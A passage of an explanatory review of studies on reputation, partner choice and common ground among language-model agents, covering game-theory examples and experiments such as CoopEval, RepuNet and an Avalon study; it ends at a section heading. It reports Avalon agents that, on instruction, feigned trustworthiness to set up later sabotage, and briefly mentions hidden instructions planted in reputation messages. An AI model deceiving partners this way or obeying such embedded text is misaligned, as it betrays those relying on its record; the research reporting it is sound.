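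Suppose a supplier cheats agent A, whose opinion of it becomes −1. Agents B and C have no information, so their opinions are 0. A and C can both talk to B but not to each other. After one round of averaging, A is at −0.5, B at −0.33 and C at 0. If they continue without new information, all three settle at −0.29. This is much milder than A's original opinion because the rule treats having no information as having a neutral opinion. If C loses contact with B before the news arrives, C stays at 0 and the agents continue to disagree until B and C are back in contact.

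In Wu's experiments, the network changes at every step. Wu measured the agents' behaviour but not how closely their opinions agreed, so the results don't show how often such splits occur. One experiment used the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as the purchase example, with 15 agents in random groups of five. Agents cooperated in about 95% of rounds with reputation and consistently defected without it. How far opinions travelled made little difference. Wu's explanation is that random regrouping soon gives every agent direct experience of most others.

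Wu also added each agent's reputation to its training reward, as Ren and colleagues did in a different form. Moving from the worst reputation to the best adds 2 points a round, while defecting gains only 1, so it isn't surprising that the agents learned to cooperate. The reward used the whole population's opinions, regardless of how far gossip travelled.

Distance mattered more in a game called Harvest, in which ten agents collect apples that stop growing back if they pick an area bare. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent for a while. By the end of training, agents collected more than 110 apples each with reputation, compared with about 50 without it. They collected more apples when opinions spread more widely. But sharing opinions with everyone made the harvest less equal, possibly because an agent with a bad reputation became a target for all the others and had little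 chance to recover. Sharing only with neighbours kept most of the benefit without this inequality. All of Wu's agents passed on their opinions truthfully.

### Choosing between a score and a message

Messages can include the context needed for a fair judgment. A score may show only a bad mark for a supplier that turned down a troublesome buyer or misunderstood the word "checked". A message can include the reason, so readers can apply their own assessment rules and know which terms to define first.

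That is a lot of text to read. At ALIGN's limit of 150 words per message, 212 messages could add up to 31,800 words. A buyer comparing three such suppliers might have to read about 95,000 words before each order, whereas a Beta score and a count take up one line.

Scores are also easier to audit. Cairn never deletes a rating, so its operator can rerun the whole calculation and get the same result. But this confirms the arithmetic, not the ratings. If a message names an order and a fault, an investigator can check that specific claim, provided the pages or the payment record still exist.

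False reports do limited damage to a score while most raters are honest. On Cairn, one rating of 0 would lower the supplier with 20 fresh ratings from 0.82 to 0.79. But no formula limits how much one vivid accusation affects a language model that reads it. Text can also contain hidden instructions to the model, which a number can't. If most raters lie, the score still looks normal, but a reader of the messages might notice 20 complaints in the same words.

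A purchasing agent could use the score and the count to narrow the field, then read the latest complaints about the suppliers it is most likely to hire. Cairn already provides this information, but Chard and colleagues didn't test whether language-model agents choose better partners when they have it.

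## How language-model agents act on a partner's record

An agent can act on a partner's record by cooperating only with partners that cooperated with others, or by choosing its partners based on their records. Researchers have tested both with language models. Agents with access to records cooperated almost never or almost always, depending on the study and the game.

### Four games and six models

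For *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues used the prisoner's dilemma from the purchase example and three other social dilemmas:

- In the public goods game, three players each keep 1 point or put it into a pool. The pool grows by half and the players split it equally, so a contributor gets back only half a point of its own contribution.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. If not, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each wants to go just below the other, which drives both down to 2.
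- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over money while a partner decides whether to share the returns. If the investor invests and the partner shares, each gets 10. If the partner keeps everything, it gets 20 and the investor gets 0. If the investor holds back and the partner doesn't share, each gets 4.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points. They labelled the moves "A0" and "A1" so that a model couldn't simply repeat what people have written about a famous game.

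Under repetition, an agent kept the same partner and saw their last three rounds together. Under simple reputation, it met new partners at random and saw what each had done in its last three rounds. Under higher-order reputation, it also saw what the partner's earlier partners had done before meeting that partner. The chance of another round was 0.8 in every case.

Tewolde and colleagues also tested two mechanisms that don't need records. A mediator plays on behalf of any agent that delegates to it. If the mediator cooperates only when both agents delegate, neither gains by refusing to delegate. Under a contract, agents give or receive points depending on their moves. For example, a contract could make a defector give its partner 2 points, so that defecting against a cooperator earns 1 point instead of 3. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them.

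In the table, 0 is the average payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the average payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Simple reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Higher-order reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
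| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts did best overall, but they require that everyone can see what each player did. The kitchenware firm may not know whether its supplier skimped, so it couldn't easily collect a penalty.

### Where records helped

In the prisoner's dilemma, every cooperative move adds 1 point to the pair's total, so the score equals the share of cooperative moves. Simple records raised cooperation from about 10% to 41%.

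The trust game score overstates how well reputation worked. Once the investor invests, the two players receive 20 points in total whether or not the partner shares, so the score doesn't measure whether the partner cheated, though only the partner has a motive to. The score of 0.67 means only that investors invested about two-thirds of the time. An investor that expects its partner to share has no reason to hold back, since investing earns it 10 points and holding back earns 6.

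Records did not improve cooperation in the traveller's dilemma, although cooperation should be easiest to sustain there. A seller that drops its price from 5 to 4 gains 1 point, but it loses 3 points in every later round if prices then collapse to 2. Under grim trigger, sustaining cooperation requires a δ of only 1/4, compared with 1/2 in the prisoner's dilemma. But in the first round of the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game, before anyone had a record, agents other than the Gemini models undercut or contributed nothing at least half the time. The records therefore mostly showed defection, and the models usually defected against partners that had just defected.

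Records also failed to make free-riding unprofitable. With simple records in the public goods game, Qwen3-30B earned 1.22 points a round and Gemini with reasoning earned 1.01. Since partners were random, Qwen probably earned more because it contributed less and others didn't punish it enough. In repeated play, Qwen lost this advantage, and Gemini without reasoning earned the most.

The models did much better in a stag hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues ran as a check. They averaged 3.67 points out of 5 without any mechanism and 4.96 with simple records, with which every model scored above 4.8. This fits the theory, because a record can remove the doubt about the partner that hinders cooperation in a stag hunt.

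### More history, less cooperation

Higher-order records are supposed to help agents tell a cheat from an agent that punished a cheat. With these models, these records lowered the score in all four dilemmas. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the information itself, or their wording of it, may do more harm than good. Their sample prompt shows how confusing the records can get, with a single match between agents 9 and 10 appearing four times, at different depths in different agents' histories.

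They also varied the number of visible rounds and the value of δ in the prisoner's dilemma. These are the shares of cooperative moves:

| Rounds visible | δ | Repetition | Simple reputation | Higher-order reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 85% | 49% | 54% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 77% | 41% | 36% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 85% | 42% | 41% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 86% | 54% | 47% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 84% | 32% | 41% |

A longer record and a higher chance of future rounds (δ) should both make cheating less attractive. Tewolde and colleagues report that shorter records and lower δ went with more cooperation under reputation, and they suggest that language models may handle long histories badly. But the table shows only one steady trend, a fall in cooperation from 54% to 32% under simple reputation as δ rises. In every other comparison, the middle setting produced the least cooperation, even under repetition. Neither poor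 memory nor impatience would explain a dip in the middle, so some of it is probably noise.

The scoring may explain part of the steady fall. Tewolde and colleagues ran a fixed number of rounds and gave later rounds less weight, to reflect the lower chance of reaching them. The first three rounds make up about two-thirds of the score at δ = 0.7 but about a third at 0.9. If agents start out fairly cooperative and become less so, the lower δ will produce a higher score even if they behave the same way at both values.

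Another finding suggests that agents became less cooperative in later rounds. Models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with a partner that had no history. Only first-round partners have no history, so the difference may be due to the round rather than the partner's good record. By later rounds, an agent may have lost points to several partners that cheated, and the prompt shows it those losses alongside its new partner's record. A fair test would compare partners with good, bad and empty records in the same round.

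The models may also have seen cooperative partners as easy to exploit. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label the reasons models gave for their moves. Under reputation, 58% of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players, and none involved rewarding or punishing a partner for past behaviour. They add that free-riding may seem easier to get away with when partners keep changing, and that a few defectors can make interactions worse for everyone.

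These results come from three runs of each combination. Tewolde and colleagues don't claim that the result for any single combination is statistically reliable and base their conclusions on the combined results. They also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more. Scores rose to 0.99 or higher under repetition, mediation and contracts, but this simulation method doesn't work for reputation, where agents play in mixed groups. All six models are older than today's strongest models.

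### An earlier experiment in which more history helped

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied an earlier generation of models in a donor game in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Each donor chose how much of its resources to give, and the recipient got twice that amount. No two agents met more than once. The donor saw what the recipient had given in the previous round, what the agent that received that gift had given in the round before that, and so on, up to three rounds back.

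Vallinder and Hughes had 12 agents play 12 rounds of a game in which they could give away resources. The richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'. They repeated this for ten generations, with five runs for each model. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more generous in three of the five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away an average of 50% to 54% of its resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group can't recover if it starts below some threshold of generosity. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement, and GPT-4o became slightly less generous in every run.

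When Vallinder and Hughes cut the visible chain from three rounds to one, Claude's improvement became weaker and Gemini's small gains disappeared. Information about earlier partners therefore seems to have helped, although perhaps not in the way theory suggests. One strategy from Claude's tenth generation based its gift on a weighted average, with 76% of the weight on the recipient's last gift, 19% on the gift by that recipient's earlier partner and 5% on the gift before that. Under the standing rule, an agent that refuses a miser keeps its good reputation. This strategy would penalise that agent twice, for its own small gift and for the miser's. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that agents may simply have learned from the longer chain how generous the whole group was.

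It is also unclear whether selection caused the improvement. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so generosity might have risen even if survival had been random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this with a neutral condition without selection. It also hides the market's rules from the agents so they can't plan around them.

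Later studies changed other parts of the design. Vallinder and Hughes used only one model in each group, while *CoopEval* mixed six and showed several of a partner's own past moves. Vallinder and Hughes also suggested letting recipients review donors, and Zhu and colleagues later did something similar with public gossip in ALIGN.

### Choosing partners by their record

Agents in *CoopEval* had to play whoever they met. If they could refuse, an honest agent could avoid a known cheat without defecting, and nobody could mistake its refusal for cheating.

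Whether refusing to deal with known cheats deters cheating depends on what a cheat can earn elsewhere. In the purchase game, a cheat earns 3 points per round from partners that don't know its record, while an honest agent earns 2. If a share q of partners know the record and refuse to deal, and the cheat earns nothing in those rounds, its average is 3(1 − q), which is less than 2 when q is more than 1/3. If it can earn 1.5 points elsewhere in those rounds, its average is 3 − 1.5q, and q must be more than 2/3. If the informed partners defect instead of refusing, the cheat earns 1 point in those rounds, and q must be more than 1/2. Refusal is therefore a stronger deterrent than defection only if the cheat can earn less than 1 point elsewhere.

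RepuNet lets agents choose which partners to keep. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran it with 20 agents built on GPT-4o mini. After each encounter, an agent describes its partner in a sentence or two, scores it from −1 to 1 and decides whether to keep a link to it for future dealings. It can also gossip to a third agent, which judges how credible the gossip is, updates its own opinion and may cut its link to the agent discussed. Each agent also keeps a description of how others probably see it.

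The agents faced three scenarios: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary programme to save electricity, and an investment in which a trustee promises to divide the proceeds in a certain way but can then break the promise. The table shows cooperation over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
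| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Results in the prisoner's dilemma were similar with two other models, Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents with good reputations formed dense clusters, while those with bad reputations lost their links. Gossip added little, and about 90% of it was positive in the energy scenario, so agents that relied on it would have heard few warnings.

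Ren, Fu and colleagues told half the agents in the prisoner's dilemma that they were altruistic and half that they were self-interested. Without RepuNet, overall cooperation was only 9%, so even the altruistic agents must have defected most of the time. With RepuNet, the self-interested agents must have cooperated at least 86% of the time if all agents played equally often. But if agents that defected lost partners and played less, the overall cooperation rate would rise even if none of those agents cooperated more often.

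The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from choosing partners, because no group had both reputations and fixed partners. Agents in the comparison groups could also form and drop links, but they had no reputations. An agent may also have become more cooperative with any partner because it had to describe how others saw it.

### Trust in a game of hidden loyalties

Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, studied partner choice in the board game Avalon, where trusting the wrong player can lose the game. In the five-player version, three players are good and two are secretly evil. A leader picks a team for each mission, the players vote on it, and any evil player on the team can make the mission fail. The good players win by completing three of five missions, unless the evil players then identify a special good player.

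Five agents running on GPT-5.1 played 50 games in a row. After each game, they learned everyone's role and wrote notes about one another, which they could read in later games. The two players with the most favourable notes after 20 games received 46% more places on approved teams over the next 30 games than the two with the least favourable notes. The difference was 38% when leaders' picks of themselves were excluded.

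The agents seem to have used reputations to choose partners, but it isn't clear that they should have. Ellawela dealt the roles at random for every game, so a player who had been good in earlier games was no more likely to be good in the next. One agent warned the others that relying on past games "can be a trap". The comparison also covers only four players, and some of the difference may come from the roles they happened to get.

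In a separate set of games with five to ten players, the evil side won 40 of 60 games when agents remembered earlier games and 48 of 60 when they didn't. The difference suggests that memory may help the good side, but it could be due to chance.

Some evil players let early missions succeed to gain trust, then sabotaged later ones. In matched sets of six games, this happened in none of the games with low reasoning effort, five with medium and four with high. It also happened in 27 of the 76 other five-player games at low effort, so the contrast seems less stark. The prompts also told evil players to seem trustworthy while deceiving the others. Still, the results show that a model can use good conduct to set up a betrayal, and a partner that relies on the record is then worse off than one that ignores it.

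### Why the studies disagree

The results are hard to compare because each study set up its agents differently:

| Study | What the agents were to pursue | What they saw | Could they avoid a partner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | Their own points | A list of past moves | No |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Their own resources, with survival for the richer half | A chain of past gifts | No |
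| Zhu and colleagues (ALIGN) | Their own long-term payoff | Public messages | No |
| Ren, Fu and colleagues | Their own gain for some, shared benefit for others | Their own judgments and gossip | Yes |
| Ellawela | Victory for their team | Their own notes on past games | Leaders chose teams |

The instructions explain some of the difference. RepuNet began with agents that had reason to reward each other's cooperation, while *CoopEval* told every model to act in its own interest. But ALIGN's agents also pursued only their own payoffs, and they mostly cooperated when they could gossip.

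A good reputation was worth more in ALIGN than in *CoopEval*, because the recipient of help gained five times what the donor gave up, compared with twice in *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, and later rounds counted for more. Cooperation could therefore be worthwhile for an agent in ALIGN even if it expected far less cooperation from its partners. In RepuNet, agents with good reputations were rewarded by keeping their partners. In *CoopEval*, every agent got another match whatever its record, so good conduct benefited an agent only if its next partner chose to reward it.

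The form of the information may matter just as much. In ALIGN and RepuNet, an agent turned each encounter into a judgment, such as a complaint or a low score. *CoopEval* gave its models a list of moves and left each model to decide for itself what counted as bad conduct. Tewolde and colleagues leave the study of records with built-in norms to future work. If the judgment makes the difference, a purchasing agent should get a judgment along with the log.

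The purchasing agent can pick any of three suppliers, so its position is closer to that of the agents in RepuNet than to that of the agents in *CoopEval*. But it can't assume that half of the suppliers are altruistic or that they are built on the same model. Perrault and Wilder found that publicity affected GPT-5.6 Sol's own choices, but that doesn't show how the model would treat a partner whose record it could read.

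A more informative experiment would start from *CoopEval*'s models, payoffs and instructions and change one feature at a time. One version would replace the list of moves with a mark, another would let agents refuse a partner, and a third would raise the benefit of cooperation from 2 points to 5. Each version should also be run with shuffled records, so that an agent sees a different agent's history under its partner's name. If shuffling doesn't change cooperation, the agents are responding to the presence of a record rather than its contents.

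## Why coordination needs common ground

The translation supplier can learn from a good record that the layout agent keeps its promises, but not whether the agent will set aside Thursday for this particular job. Until the two have promised each other something, each has to guess what the other will do.

### What each expects of the other

The stag hunt payoffs fit this choice, with the supplier's number first:

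| | Layout agent reserves Thursday | Layout agent takes other work |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier reserves Thursday** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Supplier takes other work** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

As with the hunters, the supplier should reserve only if it thinks its partner is more than 75% likely to reserve too. At 70%, reserving earns an average of 2.8, less than other work would, so the supplier should take other work even though it thinks its partner will probably reserve.

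Two agents can want the same outcome and still miss it because of what each expects the other to expect. Suppose the supplier is certain that the layout agent would prefer the joint job, but thinks the layout agent sees only a 70% chance of the supplier reserving. The layout agent will then take other work, and so should the supplier. A very small signal can shift these expectations. Yao and colleagues cite an experiment with language models in which a one-word channel raised cooperation in a stag hunt from 0% to 48.3%.

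### Conventions and precedent

The philosopher David Lewis argued that conventions are a type of coordination device and that languages rest on systems of conventions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of the word for a dog, which is "dog" in English, "chien" in French and "hond" in Dutch. Any of the three words would work, and English speakers use "dog" because other English speakers do.

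Precedent can create such expectations. If the supplier and the layout agent both reserved capacity last month and the job went well, each has reason to expect the other to do so again. Last month's arrangement need not have been the best available, as long as it is the one both think of. But both must remember it and see the new job as the same kind of job. If last month's order was for 50 pages and this one is for 400, the supplier may expect a repeat while the layout agent treats the job as new.

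People rely on precedent in conversation too. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reviews experiments in which pairs of people described unfamiliar figures to each other. Their descriptions got shorter over time, and once a pair had settled on a name, they tended to keep using it even when a more efficient one was available.

### What counts as common ground

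Paul Grice brought the term "common ground" into the study of language use in his 1967 lectures, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. As *Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) defines it, a proposition is common ground in a group if all members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on.

To accept something is to treat it as true for some reason, whether that reason is belief or something else. Only the first step of the definition allows pretence, because the later steps require belief. Two agents can price every page as if it had 300 words without believing that it does, but each must believe that the other is doing the same.

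Each speaker works from their own idea of what the common ground is. Stalnaker calls a context defective when these ideas differ, and some defects are easier to repair than others. If Alice asks Bob, who is holding his baby daughter, "how old is he?", Bob can correct her or let it pass. If she gestures vaguely at several women and says that "she" is a senator, Bob can tell that Alice thinks it's obvious which woman she means, but he doesn't know which one, so he can't just go along with it. A defect can also go unnoticed by everyone, as with the two meanings of "checked".

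New facts enter the common ground most easily through what Stalnaker calls a manifest event. When the lights go out in a room where two people are sitting, each knows it and knows that the other knows it. If they already took for granted that the clocks stop in a power cut, it also becomes common ground that the clocks have stopped.

### How speakers establish that they understand each other

Saying something doesn't guarantee that it will be understood, so speakers check that it has been. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, divide each contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, one person says something. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. The contribution is complete when both believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

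In one recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says "no". The exchange took four turns because Alan couldn't be sure Barbara had understood his question until she answered it.

Clark and Brennan describe three common kinds of positive evidence: continued attention, acknowledgements such as "uh huh", and a relevant next turn. A relevant next turn is more informative than an acknowledgement because it shows how the listener understood the words. They illustrate this with a film scene in which a woman asks Chico Marx where she can get a hold of him, and he replies that he's very ticklish. If he had said "uh huh", she wouldn't have noticed the misunderstanding. If the kitchenware firm's agent asks for checked translations and the supplier replies "OK", the agent learns very little. If the supplier replies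 that its spelling software will run on Thursday night, the agent can spot the misunderstanding and object before the firm pays.

In a conversation, a relevant next turn gives evidence of how the last one was understood while also starting a new contribution. This avoids an endless series of acknowledgements, each of which is also a message and so might seem to need its own acknowledgement.

How much evidence of understanding people want depends on what they are doing. When British telephone operators gave callers a number, the callers repeated it back more than 70% of the time. The medium also matters, because text can be reread and revised, but acknowledging a message takes more effort in text than in speech, where a listener can say "uh huh" without interrupting. Agents that exchange text are in a similar position. However, Poelitz and colleagues warn that a language model may repeat its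 partner's phrases merely because they are in the conversation, so repetition is weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a person.

### Shared knowledge and common knowledge

A fact is shared knowledge if everyone in a group knows it, and common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, use the muddy children puzzle to show why the difference matters.

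Two of the children, Alice and Bob, have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not its own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then asks several times whether anyone can prove that they are muddy. The first time, everyone says no. Alice then reasons that if her own forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud anywhere and would have known he was the muddy one. Since he said no, she must be muddy too. Bob reasons the same way, and both say yes the second time. If n children are muddy, it takes n rounds.

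Alice and Bob already knew that somebody was muddy, because they could see each other, but they could not have worked out the answer without the father's announcement. Alice thought her own forehead might be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud, so she didn't know that Bob knew somebody was muddy. Whispering the news to each child separately would not have helped.

With two muddy children, two levels of knowledge are enough. Everyone must know the fact and know that everyone knows it. Some tasks require infinitely many levels.

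### Messages that may not arrive

The standard example is the coordinated attack problem, in which two generals camped on opposite hills will win only if they attack together. They communicate by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A sends "attack at dawn" but won't attack unless he knows the message arrived, so General B sends a confirmation. B knows A is waiting for it, so B won't attack unless he knows it arrived, and A has to confirm the confirmation. Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge, but the generals always need another message before they can attack.

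Halpern and Moses prove that no fixed number of messages is enough to coordinate the attack. Suppose some number were the minimum. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the other general must attack whether it arrives or not. The last message is therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the minimum. More generally, when messages may fail, they can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have become common knowledge without them. The generals can't even guarantee that if one attacks, the other will attack eventually.

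The generals insist on certainty, while the supplier needs only a chance above 3/4. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that players who only want the highest average payoff can still fail to coordinate. The game also has two possible situations, and only one player learns which is real. The following version uses the payoffs above.

A client confirms the joint job half the time. If the client doesn't confirm, reserving earns 0 whatever the partner does, and other work earns 3. Only the supplier hears from the client. If the job is on, the supplier's mail program automatically notifies the layout agent, whose program automatically replies. The two programs keep confirming each other's messages until one is lost, which happens to each message with a 10% chance. Both agents then choose whether to reserve or do other work.

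1. If there is no job, the supplier takes other work.
2. If the layout agent has received nothing, either there is no job (probability 0.5) or the notice went missing (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). The chance that there is a job is 0.05/0.55, or 9%, so the layout agent takes other work.
3. If the supplier has sent the notice but received no reply, either the notice went missing (0.1) or the reply did (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance that it was the notice is 0.1/0.19, or 53%, and in that case the layout agent takes other work, as in step 2. The chance that it reserves is therefore at most 47%, so the supplier takes other work.
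4. If the layout agent has received the notice and replied but heard nothing more, the same calculation gives a 53% chance that its reply went missing. The supplier would then take other work, as in step 3, so the layout agent does too.

The same reasoning applies after every further message, even with a more reliable connection. If only 1% of messages go missing, an average of 99 get through before the exchange stops, but the chance that an agent's last message went missing is still just over 50%. Both agents know that the job is on and know dozens of further facts about what the other knows, yet neither reserves. *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's conclusion also holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players.

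The result depends on the payoffs and on the players following the reasoning to the end. If other work paid 1 instead of 3, an agent would need only a 25% chance that its partner would reserve, and the 47% in step 3 could be enough.

### Getting by without common knowledge

In the mail game, the endless confirmations cause the trouble. Each agent expects a reply to its last message, so silence makes it doubt that the message arrived. Suppose instead that the supplier's program sends one notice and the layout agent's program never replies. The supplier is then 90% sure the notice arrived. If the layout agent reserves whenever it gets a notice, reserving earns the supplier an average of 3.6, more than 3. When the layout agent gets the notice, it knows the job is on and can expect 4. Coordination is therefore possible with fewer confirmations, although the agents may still fail to coordinate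 if each expects the other to hold back.

A third party can also inform both agents. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator and shows that the players can then choose the risky joint action if messages rarely fail. Suppose a platform sends each agent a notice that has an independent 10% chance of going missing. An agent that receives its notice is 90% sure that its partner did too. With the payoffs here, reserving is worthwhile as long as fewer than a quarter of notices go missing.

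Game theorists describe this using common p-belief, in which everyone believes something with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. When both notices arrive, the agents have common 0.9-belief that both arrived. In the mail game, each agent always thinks the probability that its last message failed to arrive is more than one half, so the agents never reach the common 3/4-belief in the job that they need.

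People who hear a public announcement can also see who else is listening. Software agents don't share a room, and Halpern and Moses warn that imitating a public announcement by passing messages is surprisingly hard. Even guaranteed delivery is not enough. Suppose messages always arrive, either at once or after five seconds, and the supplier sends one at noon. Five seconds later, the supplier knows that the layout agent has the message. But the layout agent doesn't know when the message was sent, so it can't tell when the supplier reached that conclusion. Each further level of knowledge takes another five seconds, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the agents never reach it.

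Agreeing on timing removes this problem. Suppose a message always arrives within five seconds and includes the time it was sent. If both agents read the same clock, its sending becomes common knowledge five seconds after that time. If their clocks may differ by a second, a message sent at noon can state that it will have arrived by the time both clocks show six seconds past noon. Each agent then knows this when its own clock shows that time, which Halpern and Moses call timestamped common knowledge. Two agents could use this by agreeing that new terms take effect at a stated time, late enough for the slowest delivery. This works only if delivery times have a limit, which a congested network may not guarantee.

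Halpern and Moses prove that no new fact can become common knowledge, even among people, without perfect timekeeping, which no real system has. Everyday coordination is still possible because people rarely need to act at exactly the same time. A group can also act as if it had common knowledge, as long as its members never observe anything that contradicts this. A similar risk arises in databases when sites record a transaction at slightly different moments, so their records briefly disagree. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes a revised definition of common knowledge, under which many of the usual analyses still apply where common knowledge in the traditional sense never arises.

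### Signals that software agents could use

Designers could give agents several kinds of evidence about what they have in common with a partner, but none covers everything an agent needs to know about that partner.

| Signal | What it makes common | What it leaves private |
|---|---|---|
| Shared message log | The exact words and order of the messages | Whether the partner has read them and how it interprets them |
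| Acknowledged commitments | Which terms one side proposed and the other accepted | Whether both mean the same thing, and whether the partner can deliver |
| Common protocol or vocabulary | The message format and the meaning of defined terms | The partner's goals and its use of undefined terms |
| Record of joint history | What the two did together and how it turned out | Whether the partner treats the new job as the same kind |
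| Knowledge of running the same model | The same training and probably similar habits | Prompts, tools, memory and the owner's instructions |

The ideal log is like a memory that several processors share. Halpern and Moses point out that if processors know only what is in that memory, anything one of them knows is automatically common knowledge. Real agents also have private information, and an agent may read only the latest part of a long log. In a study of people planning the layout of a bank, a shared workspace improved their recall of the arguments but had no significant effect on their recall of the solutions, perhaps because they had already taken care to agree on those. An agent log may likewise be most useful for reasons and exceptions that neither side bothers to confirm.

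An acknowledgement is stronger evidence of common ground if it restates the terms of the commitment, as in "A second translator will read all 400 pages by noon on Friday" rather than "confirmed". The mail game suggests that agents should also agree in advance which confirmation is the last one needed.

A shared protocol gives agents common ground, much as belonging to a community does for people. Licensed drivers all know what a red light means, and each can rely on the others knowing it. Designers can give agents this kind of knowledge before the agents meet, including the rule for judging conduct that a reputation system needs. If the protocol's vocabulary changes, some agents will keep using the old meanings for a while, so a new version needs a stated starting time.

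Agents can draw precedents from their joint history only if both still have a record of it. If an operator resets the layout agent's memory, the supplier may keep relying on an arrangement that the layout agent no longer has a record of. A reputation record can't replace the lost memory unless it describes the arrangement as well as giving a rating.

An agent that runs the same model as its partner has some reason to think the partner will interpret an ambiguous word as it would. This is common ground only if each agent knows that they run the same model and knows that the other knows it, and a partner can lie about which model it runs. Running the same model also doesn't guarantee better coordination. When Yao and colleagues had agents divide scarce resources between strongly conflicting projects, each pair of different models did at least as well as either model paired with itself.

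## How language-model agents build, keep and lose common ground

Two agents that meet for the first time may each attach a different meaning to the same signal. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a small game to test how language models handle this. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, or she can signal for free by turning a light on or leaving it off, though they have never agreed what the light means.

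Alice should use the light only if Bob is more than 75% likely to read it as she intended. Without a convention, the chance that he will is about 50%, so she should remove the wall and take the certain 5 points. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro treated a lit lamp as usually meaning "cat", while GPT-5.2 treated "dog" as its natural meaning.

GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. Its rate of removing the wall fell from about 75% to about 5%, and the rest of the time it turned the light on whichever animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. Newer models aren't reliably better, since GPT-5.6 Sol removes the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. When Hayler and colleagues gave both players the same short text of general coordination principles, the agents consistently removed the wall.

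### Dividing resources by talking

Agents that can talk don't have to guess what a signal means. Yao and colleagues studied how well they use this advantage in a four-round game where two agents buy from a shared pool of resources such as wood, stone and gold. Each agent has private projects that turn a particular mix into points, for example three wood and two stone into 50 points. In each round, the agents send up to five messages each and then submit their purchases at the same time. If they ask for more of any resource than the pool holds, both get nothing for that round. Otherwise both score, and each sees what the other bought.

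Yao and colleagues measured conflict by dividing the most two agents could earn together by the total they would earn if each could ignore the other. A ratio of 1 means their goals don't conflict. If each could earn 100 points alone but they can earn at most 100 together, the ratio is 0.5. They ran 720 games with every pairing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Each model could find the best joint plan alone when it had all the information, so weak reasoning doesn't explain why pairs missed it.

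The table compares pairs of the same model with and without messages. Efficiency is the pair's points as a share of the most it could have earned.

| Conflict | Efficiency, no talk | Efficiency, talk | Rounds within supply, no talk | Rounds within supply, talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (0.5) | 18.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 69.5% |
| Moderate (0.8) | 29.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% |
| None (1.0) | 56.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 91.2% |

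Silent pairs did badly even when their goals didn't conflict. Each agent may have several equally good plans, and some combinations of those plans exceed the supply, so the agents still have to coordinate. Talking raised the share of rounds with the best joint plan from 39.7% to 70.2% when there was no conflict, and from 7.5% to 33.0% when conflict was strong.

In 81.7% of the games, the pair reached the best plan in at least one round, though pairs couldn't do so reliably. Yao and colleagues write that pairs consistently fail to reach it, which seems too strong.

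### When a shared history helps and when it traps

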